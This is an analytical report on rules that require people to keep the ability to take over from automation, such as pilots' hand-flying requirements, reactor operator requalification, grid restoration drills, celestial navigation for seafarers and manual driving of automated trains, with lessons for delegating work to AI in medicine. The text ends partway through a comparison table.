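# Requiring humans to stay able to take over: manual-proficiency and skill-retention mandates as limits on automation

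## What a human-competence mandate is

A human-competence mandate, or competence mandate for short, is a rule requiring specified people or organisations to remain able to do a task without the automation that normally does it. Most of these rules predate today's AI. Pilots and reactor operators work under versions of them. Aviation regulators returned to the subject after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, minutes after its autopilot disconnected. The idea has now spread to medicine, where hospitals use AI to read scans.

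A human-competence mandate requires people to remain able to do a task without automation, but leaves open who or what does it in any given case. For example, a legislature worried about AI reading medical scans could require doctors to remain able to read them with the AI switched off. A hospital could then let the AI read nearly every scan, as long as its doctors kept up the skill in some way. A decision mandate instead requires a human to make, approve or review particular decisions. If the legislature required a doctor to approve every reading before anyone acted on it, the hospital would have to involve a doctor in every case, even a doctor who could no longer read scans alone.

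The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a working draft for lawmakers to adopt, contains both a competence requirement and a review requirement. It reserves imaging AI for licensed physicians trained to interpret images without it. A separate clause requires such a physician to check the AI's output before anyone decides on a patient's care. The American College of Radiology (2023) had told the US Senate's health committee that it wanted such users because they can recognise unexpected failures in the tool and limit the damage.

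Existing statutes tend to impose decision mandates. Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records created with it. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000. The law requires practitioners to hold a licence, but not to stay able to reach the diagnosis without the software.

California's AB 1979 is harder to classify. The April 2026 draft required a licensed professional to use independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a clinical decision based on software output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The board's later *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, which required facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The bill became law on 30 September,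 according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a bill-tracking page. "Ability" could mean skill, or it could mean freedom, so that an employer may not make the decision in a nurse's place. The summaries of the bill mention neither practice nor testing, so freedom seems the better reading, and in that case AB 1979 is not a competence mandate.

### Delegation, reversion and the loss of skill

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an automated system, including an AI system. People can delegate work while keeping authority over it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, often described having the AI do much of an activity while a person controlled the important decisions. A decision mandate makes that human control a legal requirement.

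*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, borrows the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that draws up the options can gain real authority even though managers still sign the decisions. A competence mandate rests on the hope that someone who could do the work alone has their own grounds for refusing to sign.

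Unaided competence is the ability to perform a task to a stated standard with specified tools switched off. The tools need to be specified because almost everyone still uses some. For example, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has an airspeed indicator. Reversion is the switch from automated to human operation, whether planned or caused by a failure.

Deskilling, in the sense relevant to competence mandates, is a person's loss of a skill through lack of use. The word also has an older sense, the breaking-up of a job into standard pieces that need less expertise, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) traces to Braverman's work of 1974.

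Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the task from the start. Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, describes a trainee doctor who meets a confusing case and asks an AI tool for the likely diagnoses before writing any assessment. If that happens every time, the trainee practices editing lists of diagnoses but never producing them. Senior doctors can be affected too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven within one clinician's practice, so a doctor with decades of experience can still meet a condition for which they never built up the relevant knowledge.

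The distinction matters when drafting a rule, because a requirement to keep in practice does little for someone who never learned the skill. That person needs a training requirement instead.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for keeping operators in practice is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about process plants. Bainbridge argues that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks are not chosen because people are good at them. They are mostly watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or fetching someone who can.

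Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the target, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings around the target. Bainbridge holds that the fine timing needed for smooth control deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has been monitoring a plant may now control it like a beginner. An out-of-practice operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

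It also requires knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom course cannot replace. They also need up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to rescue an automated plant quickly doesn't have that time.

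An operator takes over because something has gone wrong, so the plant probably needs unusual handling. The operator then needs above-average skill, despite having had less practice than most.

Bainbridge argues against relying on an operator who only watches. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if engineers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject. Both problems also count against decision mandates, since the person who approves an AI's output is a kind of monitor.

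Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse over time. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and those plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would not have. Doctors took up the term "never-skilling" for this four decades later. She also expected the problem to get worse as automation became more reliable. Operators get constant practice at a plant with frequent alarms, so the system that rarely needs help may need the most spending on training.

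Bainbridge's logic is strong, but her paper reports no experiment of her own. The studies she cites on manual control compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and they establish that skill makes a difference. She more or less asserts that the skill fades with disuse, though her conclusion depends heavily on how fast it fades.

Her remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers found that laughable, to give them simulator practice. Because simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, she preferred training in general strategies to drilled responses. She thought a process should stop automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, no human can help. If reliable automatic protection is also impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody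 should build the plant. Her case for human skill is therefore strongest for systems that cannot just stop and that fail slowly enough for a person to act. She gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which the crew must stabilise because they cannot shut it down.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for passing tasks between people and AI agents, applies the argument to AI. Agents take over the routine work, leaving people only the unusual cases and failures, which they are no longer ready to handle. The paper's tentative remedy, similar to Bainbridge's period of manual control, is for the system to occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. The paper also raises a concern about junior staff, because the narrow, repetitive tasks they learn from are the ones most likely to go to AI.

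### The six parts of a mandate

Turning Bainbridge's advice into a rule that someone can enforce means settling six things:

1. whom the rule covers;
2. which task they must be able to do, and with which tools switched off;
3. what standard they must reach;
4. how often they must practise;
5. how anyone tests them;
6. what follows if they fail.

People already disagree about which tasks a mandate should cover. A physician's newsletter, samirgrovermd, argues that some never-skilling, where people never learn a skill because a machine does the task, is almost certain because insisting on manual work is inefficient when a safe, regulated automated alternative exists. On this view, people must decide which skills to let go and which to keep at a safe baseline. That seems right, and it makes a mandate covering every task a machine can do hard to defend.

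Existing rules often have only some parts of a human-competence mandate. Under eCFR's *Quality standards*, a physician who interprets mammograms in the US must have read at least 960 of them over 24 months. One who falls short must read up to 240 under supervision before working alone again. But that paragraph of the regulation has no condition about software, so a reading done with AI assistance would seem to count like any other. Under the radiologists' model law, the physician must be qualified to work without the AI, but the law sets no interval for practice and no test of whether the physician still has the ability.

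### A worked example: instrument flight in the United States

Section 61.57 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets a recency requirement for instrument flight, which means flying by reference to cockpit instruments, typically because cloud hides the ground. A recency requirement lets licence holders keep performing a task only if they have performed it within a set period. The text below is from *Recent flight experience* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, as it stood on 6 August 2026.

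The rule covers anyone who acts as pilot in command under instrument flight rules, or in weather below the minimums for visual flight. Airline captains are exempt if they meet separate airline requirements. So are charter captains, for whom eCFR's *Pilot in command* requires a recurring instrument proficiency check. The rule still applies to private owners, among others.

The pilot must fly six instrument approaches (descents towards a runway on instrument guidance), carry out holding procedures (flying a set pattern while waiting), and intercept and track courses using electronic navigation. The pilot can do this in real cloud, while wearing a device that blocks the view outside, or all in an approved simulator or training device.

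There is no standard for this routine practice. Six ragged approaches count for as much as six good ones.

The interval is the six calendar months before the month of the flight. For any flight in September, it runs from 1 March to 31 August.

A pilot who keeps up the required practice does not have to take a test, and the pilot's own log serves as evidence. Pilots need an instrument proficiency check only after a long lapse. The check covers areas of operation from the Federal Aviation Administration's published certification standards, and either an examiner or an authorised flight instructor can give it.

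A pilot without the recent experience automatically loses the privilege of commanding flights under instrument rules, but keeps the licence and can still fly in good weather. For the next six months, the pilot can restore the privilege by flying the missing approaches and other tasks. After that, the pilot must pass the proficiency check.

So the section has all six parts, although it sets a standard and a test only for people who have let their practice lapse badly. Another weakness as a competence mandate is that its instrument paragraph may not require pilots to fly by hand. To carry passengers, a pilot must also have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The instrument paragraph lacks those words and requires only that the pilot have "performed and logged" the approaches. On a plain reading, that may include an approach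 that the autopilot flew while the pilot programmed it and watched. A pilot could then meet the requirement while badly out of practice at flying by hand.

A less well-known paragraph of the same section comes closer to what Bainbridge wanted. Pilots who fly with night vision goggles must, among other tasks, have switched from flying with the goggles to flying without them and back again three times, as sole manipulator of the controls. They must have done this within the previous two months if they carry passengers, or four if they do not. The rule requires pilots to practise reversion itself, although goggles are an aid to sight and not automation.

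### An indirect limit on delegation

A pilot who meets the instrument requirement may leave the autopilot engaged for almost the whole of every flight, but one who has fallen behind may not command the flight, even with a perfect autopilot. A competence mandate like this doesn't bar the automation of any task, and it restricts delegation only through the resources needed to keep people able to take over. A direct limit instead bars the automation of certain tasks, however skilled the staff are. For example, according to the digest carried by CalMatters, California's AB 1979 prohibits health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

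How much a mandate limits automation depends on its details. If people must practice on real work, some of that work has to stay with them, and only the rest can be automated. If simulator sessions count, as they do for instrument flight, an operator could in principle automate every real task and still comply. A mandate can also limit operations through staffing, because an operator without enough qualified people has to cut back, however capable its machines are.

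The rest of this report is about whether requiring humans to stay competent limits delegation to AI more durably than requiring humans to make the decisions. Decision mandates are easier to write and check, but people can end up signing their approval without reviewing anything. A competence mandate might hold up better, since an examiner can watch someone try to do the job. It might also become a formality if, for example, pilots fill their logs with approaches that the autopilot flew.

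## Aviation's guidance on flying by hand after Air France 447

Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have repeatedly urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Nearly all of this is advice. The binding US rule from the same period requires airline pilots to practise a short list of manoeuvres in a simulator every two or three years, but sets no minimum for hand-flying on real flights.

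Air France 447 is the best-known accident behind the concern about pilots' manual flying skills. Poor flying was only part of what went wrong, and the pilots held all the required licences and ratings.

### The loss of Air France 447

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres. The BEA, the French air-accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012, after recovering the flight recorders.

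At about 2:00 on 1 June, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ten minutes later, ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. The flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

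The less experienced copilot was flying. As the aircraft rolled to the right, he moved his sidestick from side to side almost as far as it would go. He pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying set take-off power and kept pulling the nose up. Neither copilot mentioned the warning, then or later. The ice distorted the displayed speeds for only about a minute. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

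The design of the stall warning probably made recovery harder. The system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, valid readings returned and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

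### Which failures were handling and which were diagnosis

The first failure was in manual skill. The BEA called the copilot's nose-up inputs abrupt, excessive, and unsuitable for high altitude, where the margin before a stall is very small. The aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mostly to keep its wings level. His roll corrections were so large that they kept the aircraft rolling, a mistake Bainbridge described as typical of inexperienced operators.

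The failure that followed was mostly one of diagnosis. Both copilots noticed that they had lost their speed indications, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The messages on their screens changed quickly and listed consequences of the problem, such as the loss of autothrust, but not the problem itself. The simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed that the crew had done some months earlier had included no such messages.

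The copilots then failed to recognise the stall. The flying copilot may have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced power at one point and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer. The bars had reappeared and indicated that he should raise the nose. These explanations are hypotheses, because he never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

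The two kinds of failure are hard to separate completely. Airbus and Air France expected a crew to steady the aircraft and then work out the fault. This crew never steadied it, so they were creating a second problem while trying to diagnose the first.

Earlier incidents suggest that handling, more than misdiagnosis, was the decisive failure in the first minute of the Air France 447 emergency. Other crews had lost their speed indications in cruise, and in the cases the BEA studied they never applied the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. But none of the known incidents had involved a large departure from the flight path. It seems that misdiagnosis was common and survivable, and that the climb set Air France 447 apart. Poor handling in the first minute doesn't explain why three pilots failed to recognise the stall for the rest of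 the flight.

The handling failure looks more like never-skilling than deskilling. Neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, and on real flights the autopilot did all the flying at that height. Stall recognition is more likely to have been a skill that faded, because the copilots had met stalls in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions for an earlier aircraft type, always at low altitude. An internal Air France report had also found that some long-haul pilots, and some who had come straight from flying school, flew poorly.

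Before the outward flight to Rio, the copilot in the left seat had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he took the controls on that flight to get the recent experience his ratings required. The landing in Rio kept his ratings valid but gave him no practice in hand-flying at 35,000 feet. The flying copilot had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days, with one landing and two take-offs. Recency requirements maintain only the skills they cover, and none covered the high-altitude hand-flying that this crew turned out to need.

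The BEA recommended that EASA require regular manual-handling exercises covering the approach to a stall and stall recovery, including at high altitude. This would be a narrow competence mandate, limited to practising a specific task in training. It does not call for more hand-flying with passengers on board.

### Asiana 214

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. According to a summary in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had not properly understood the aircraft's automation, had let the airspeed drop through poor monitoring and had failed to break off the landing properly. Air France 447 differed in that its pilots had lost their automation.

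The division is not exact. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, the International Civil Aviation Organization's Pan-American safety group, uses Asiana 214 as an example of what happens when pilots lack manual practice. It notes that the accident report mentions weak manual proficiency several times and counts it as a contributing factor.

Crews also need practice with some systems on and others off, for example with the autopilot disconnected and the autothrottle still setting the power, because practice with everything off would not teach them what the automation will do in a particular mode. The FAA's later guidance recommends such combinations.

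### The first advice and the binding rule

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002), a one-page alert published in January 2013, advises airlines to give pilots suitable opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary scheduled flights. The alert is based on an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors, and it does not mention Air France 447.

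EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (SIB 2013-05) followed in April 2013. Its recommendations are also not mandatory, as stated on every page. EASA found that airline policies across Europe varied greatly. Some required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect the automation whenever possible below a certain height. EASA left each airline to identify good opportunities for practice but asked it to agree the conditions with its national authority.

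Binding law came in November 2013, when the FAA published a new training rule for US airlines. Its docket number dates from 2008, so the rulemaking began before Air France 447, but the list of manoeuvres covers much of what defeated that crew. The current text, in eCFR's *Pilots*, is section 121.423 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires airlines to train every pilot, on each type of aircraft, in:

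- slow flight, flown by hand;
- loss of reliable airspeed, flown by hand;
- an instrument departure and arrival, flown by hand;
- recovery from an upset, meaning an unsafe condition that may end in loss of control;
- recovery from a full stall and, on aircraft that have one, from activation of the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down near a stall;
- recovery from a bounced landing.

Pilots must have completed the training on bounced landings within the 36 calendar months before they fly for the airline, and the rest of the listed training within 24. They train in an advanced full-motion simulator, although the FAA can approve another method for up to 12 months at a time, for instance where simulators are scarce.

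This is a real competence mandate, and it is clearer on most points than the instrument-flight rule for private pilots. It specifies who must train, on which tasks and how often, and an airline pilot who misses the training cannot fly. It is vaguer about the standard, requiring pilots to complete the training "satisfactorily" without defining the word. It also sets no altitude for the stall exercise, although the BEA had asked for practice at high altitude.

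Like the instrument-flight rule, this one has little effect on how much an airline automates, because airlines can satisfy it with simulator sessions alone. They also had a long time to prepare, since they did not have to comply until 2019.

### Why the FAA advises against quotas

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), an alert numbered SAFO 17007, is advisory like its predecessor but much more detailed. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. At least periodically, that should include the whole departure and the whole arrival, and it could include the entire flight. The captain decides case by case, based on factors such as the weather, the time of day, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and how tired and experienced the crew are.

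The alert then advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on all manual flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

The FAA doesn't explain its warning about quotas any further, but the rest of the alert suggests a reason. The captain is supposed to judge whether a flight is safe to practise on, and a captain who is three hours short at the end of the month has a reason to disconnect the autopilot in weather or traffic where it should stay on. Hours are also a crude measure. An hour of holding a steady course in calm air is worth less as practice than a few crosswind approaches, but it would count for far more of the quota.

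Most airline pilots also could not come close to ten hours of manual flying a month. Pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight, according to flight data reported by RASG-PA. At five minutes per flight, a pilot would need 120 flights a month to reach ten hours.

The FAA's own rule for instrument flight sets a quota of six approaches in six months, which a pilot can fill in a simulator, so its objection cannot be to counting practice as such. The drawback of leaving the choice to the captain is that a captain can find a respectable reason to keep the autopilot on for every flight of the year and still follow the guidance. Advice of this kind protects the safety of the individual flight but relies on captains' goodwill to maintain manual flying skill.

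The exception for scientific evidence means that a quota would be acceptable if someone could show how much practice a pilot needs. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) repeats the warning five years later and tightens the exception slightly by requiring the evidence to be "validated".

### The newer guidance

Advisory Circular 120-123, which the FAA lists as active, is the most ambitious of the documents, but it too is only advice and says at the start that it does not have the force of law. It advises airlines to adopt the principle that each pilot is responsible for being fully able to fly the aircraft by hand, for the entire flight if necessary. It also recommends evaluating that ability regularly, partly through unexpected scenarios, because familiar exercises may not measure real skill.

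Under the circular, manual flying includes physical control of the aircraft, communication within the crew, and mental skills such as judging the situation and planning the flight path without the moving map. According to the FAA, accident and incident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual errors in abnormal situations because of weak cognitive skills. The circular fits Air France 447 better than the 2013 alert did, since practice in smooth handling alone would not have taught the crew to recognise a stall.

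EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of its 2013 bulletin, is more cautious than the American guidance. EASA notes that the FAA circular allows extensive manual flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights. It also decided that the problem did not, for now, justify a Safety Directive. Airlines should still describe the conditions for manual flying in their manuals, but EASA no longer asks them to agree those conditions with the national authority.

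The American rule, section 121.423, has not become stricter either. Its eCFR text as of July 2026 lists no amendment after June 2024. The main change in these documents in 2025 and 2026 was therefore a revision to a piece of advice.

### What works against practice on the line

High-altitude airspace limits where pilots can practise flying by hand. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft now fly with 1,000 feet of vertical separation instead of 2,000, and airlines require the autopilot there because it holds altitude precisely. The FAA's first alert therefore suggested practising outside such airspace. This is sensible for any single flight, but it leaves pilots with no real practice in the conditions that Air France 447 met. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), from the airlines' trade association, adds that airlines seldom train pilots for high-altitude cruise in the simulator.

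At lower altitudes, crews generally use automation to fly the precise arrival and departure routes that satellite navigation has made possible. In a 2016 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counted more than 1,550 of these procedures in the United States. Seven of the country's ten busiest airports had significantly increased their use of satellite-guided arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The routes save fuel and fit more aircraft into the same airspace, but by adding them, regulators reduce the opportunities for the manual flying they encourage.

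Company policy is another obstacle. Of the nine US airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. The policy's wording resembles the FAA's advice, but the airline's managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

Pilots may also avoid practice because they fear discipline. Airlines check recorded flight data for deviations from normal flying, and a pilot flying by hand is usually less precise than the autopilot. IATA found that pilots at some airlines avoid manual flying for this reason. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, includes similar later comments from airline training managers. One comment was that less experienced pilots practise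 less than experienced ones, though they should practise more.

Regulators have not quite settled what to do about this. EASA wants airlines to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision. RASG-PA asks airlines to tolerate more variation from pilots who are practising and to dispel the fear of punishment. An airline could do both, but only if pilots believe the data won't be used against them.

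Long flights also carry more pilots than there are seats at the controls, so long-haul pilots share a small number of take-offs and landings, as the Air France crew did.

### The 2016 audit

In January 2016, three years after the FAA's first alert, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published its audit, the closest thing to an outside test of whether the early advice worked. The office chose nine of 81 US airlines at random, interviewed managers, pilots and FAA inspectors, and examined 19 simulator training plans.

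Its main finding on manual flying was that the FAA did not know how much pilots flew by hand. The agency had never determined whether the alert had led airlines to offer pilots more opportunities to do so. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their own data on autopilot use. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills.

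Formal tests did not necessarily measure how well pilots flew by hand. FAA rules required pilots to show that they could handle take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but let them use varying amounts of automation. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training opportunities to keep up their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to the 2013 training rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough, and left the recommendation open. They had also asked for measures of how well pilots monitor the aircraft and each other, because only five of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. The FAA agreed to define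 a monitoring pilot's duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

In 2017 the FAA told airlines not to set quotas without scientific evidence. The audit had found a year earlier that the agency had no way of knowing how much pilots flew by hand, and it is hard to see how anyone would produce the evidence without that information.

### What pilots report, and whether anything has changed

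The largest body of testimony comes from the IATA survey, whose results RASG-PA's advisory uses. IATA sent 42 questions to more than 8,000 people in the industry and received answers from 5,650 pilots, 56% of them captains. The pilots said that manual skills remain essential to safety and that pilots can lose them without regular practice. Many had very few opportunities to fly by hand because of regulations or airline policy.

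Only 36% of pilots worldwide said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. In Latin America and the Caribbean, RASG-PA reports, 70% said their airline supported it within specific limits. When asked about their recent manual flying, pilots in that region most often answered take-off and landing only (28%), and 1% answered high-altitude cruise.

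The survey responses are opinions from people who chose to answer, and the auditors cite research in which pilots overestimated their own manual skills. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how well pilots fly, though it is good evidence of airline policies and what pilots fear.

None of these documents shows that pilots fly by hand more than they did in 2013. RASG-PA's figure of less than five minutes per flight has no earlier measurement to compare it with. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training* asked airlines what actions they had taken in response to the 2017 alert, not how long their pilots flew by hand. EASA's description of European airline policies in 2025 is almost word for word the one from 2013, with the same range from using full automation at all times to disconnecting it whenever possible. EASA may have reused the text, but it did not report an improvement.

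There is also no evidence here that the guidance has reduced accidents. IATA wrote in 2020 that the rate of accidents in which pilots lose control in flight had fallen, although these accidents still caused the most deaths. It did not credit manual practice for the fall, and aircraft had improved over the same period. IATA's *Safety Report 2020* ranked manual handling first among the crew errors that contributed to that year's accidents, but the pandemic had cut international passenger demand by about three-quarters and distorted the statistics. Fatal loss-of-control accidents are also very rare. Three of them killed 75 people worldwide in 2021, so one more or fewer would have changed that year's rate by a third.

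## Recurrent manual training in nuclear power, electricity grids, shipping and rail

The FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts, regardless of how much time they spend controlling the reactor by hand. Electricity grids, shipping and rail also have rules, and the rules across these industries differ most in whether anyone retests the skill after a person first qualifies.

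### Nuclear power

A US reactor operator's licence covers a single plant and lasts six years. Section 55.53 in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires the operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the licensed role every calendar quarter to keep the licence active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague before working alone again, including a complete tour of the plant and all the handovers between shifts. These supervised hours restore the up-to-date knowledge of the process that Bainbridge thought operators needed before taking over.

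The quota is easy to meet. A single control-room position, staffed around the clock, provides about 273 eight-hour shifts a quarter, enough to keep 39 people active. Any shift counts, whatever happens on it, so an operator who spends the quarter watching a reactor run at steady power still meets the requirement.

Section 55.59, on requalification, does more to protect manual skill. Operators go through a training programme of up to 24 months, then promptly start the next one. They must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. They must also cover 27 listed control manipulations and plant events, where these apply to the plant's design, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years.

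The annual items include starting up and shutting down the reactor, changing its power by at least 10% with the control rods in manual, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. The two-year items include control rods that won't move, a break in a main steam line, and the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity, meaning how strongly the nuclear chain reaction tends to grow or die away. This last item is the closest to pilots' reversion to manual flying.

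Operators can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant, because some events, such as a loss of coolant, can't be practiced safely on a real reactor. An amendment that took effect in May 1987 added simulators to the requalification rules, according to the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal. If a plant uses its real control panel for an emergency exercise, the operators discuss what they would do and don't have to touch the controls. Senior operators get credit for directing a manipulation that someone else performs.

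The 27 items are a default, because the NRC may instead approve a programme based on a "systems approach to training". Under this approach, the plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives from it, trains and tests people against them, and revises the course according to how they perform at work. The examination and the annual test are required either way.

The operating test draws on a list of skills in section 55.45, which include identifying alarms and taking the right remedial action, and working the console controls to move the reactor between shutdown and a set power level. The plant can usually give the test itself under its approved programme, though the NRC may run its own. The requalification section sets no numerical pass mark and is lenient on failure, since the NRC "may" require more training before the operator returns to duty but does not have to. Licence renewal is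 stricter, because the NRC renews licences only for operators who have passed their tests.

Even so, this mandate is much fuller than the American rules for pilots. It covers normal operation as well as emergencies, explicitly requires manual control, and tests people whether or not they have kept up their practice.

### Electricity grids

Grid operators train to restore power after a widespread blackout, a task most of them will never do. It involves starting the few generators that can run without outside power, using them to energise a path to other power stations, and reconnecting customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay in balance.

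The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for most of the continent's high-voltage grid. Its power-restoration standard, EOP-005-3, took effect in 2019 and requires companies that operate transmission lines to train their control-room operators in restoration every year. Field workers who would perform unusual switching tasks during a restoration need only two hours of training every two calendar years. A companion standard, EOP-006-3, requires the coordinators who oversee whole regions to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year, and to invite each transmission company in their restoration plan to at least one every two years.

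A third standard, PER-005-2, in effect since 2016, covers everyday work. Each company must list the real-time tasks on which the grid's reliability depends, train its operators in them, and verify at least once that each operator can do the assigned tasks. The company must verify again within six months of adding or modifying a task, but the standard does not require retesting operators on tasks that stay the same.

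These standards are also vague about which tools operators must be able to work without. A company can hold a restoration drill with all its control-room software working, although a cyberattack could disable that software as well as cut the power. The standards require people to know how to rebuild a grid, which is valuable, but only loosely require the ability to do it without that software.

### Shipping

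The international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, requires officers in charge of a navigational watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more to be able to fix the ship's position from the sun and stars, as well as from landmarks and by electronic means. Satellite navigation has made the stars unnecessary on almost every voyage, so the convention requires officers to know how to navigate without the tool they normally use.

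The rule requires officers to learn the skill, though, and does little to make them keep it. Every five years they must show that they are still professionally competent, usually by having served at sea for 12 months in the previous five years or three months in the previous six months. That route doesn't require any star sights, so an officer who last used a sextant as a cadet can keep renewing the certificate for decades.

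The US Navy, which trains its officers separately, dropped celestial navigation from the Naval Academy curriculum in 2006 and brought it back in 2015. An academy instructor told the *Capital Gazette* that the Navy had stopped teaching it because computers did the job so well, but that there was no backup. By 2015, officers were worried about attacks on satellite navigation.

Most of the midshipmen who passed through in between had never learned celestial navigation, so a refresher would not have helped them. The Navy got help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had kept teaching the subject because future merchant officers needed it for their certificates. A weak mandate, with no recurrent practice, can therefore still preserve the teachers and course material needed to recover a skill, even if many of the certified officers are badly out of practice.

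### Rail

The US rule for self-driving trains comes closest to what Bainbridge proposed. It is in section 236.1047 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the rules on positive train control, a safety system that stops a train if its driver misses a signal. One paragraph of the section covers railroads that use such a system to drive trains automatically.

The railroad must train its drivers to return to fully manual operation after a failure. It must also maintain their manual skills, which is the rule's stated purpose, by having them start and stop the train by hand on an appropriate number of trips. Drivers must also drive manually for a four-hour work period, spend four hours in a simulator, or use another method that the railroad has discussed with employees' representatives and the regulator has approved. The railroad's safety plan sets how often they must do this.

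The starts and stops have to take place on a train, so some trips must stay partly manual however good the automation becomes. But "appropriate" could mean very few trips.

### The rules compared

| Field and rule | Task | Interval | Test | Legal force | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59 | Operate the reactor, including by hand and in emergencies | Shifts every quarter; training cycle of up to 24 months | Written examination; operating test every year | Federal regulation | Too few shifts: 40 supervised hours. Failed test: NRC may require retraining |
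| Grids: NERC PER-005-2, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3 | Restore power after a blackout; perform the company's listed tasks | Restoration training every year | Each listed task at least once | Mandatory standards, enforceable in the US under federal law | Possible fine for the company |
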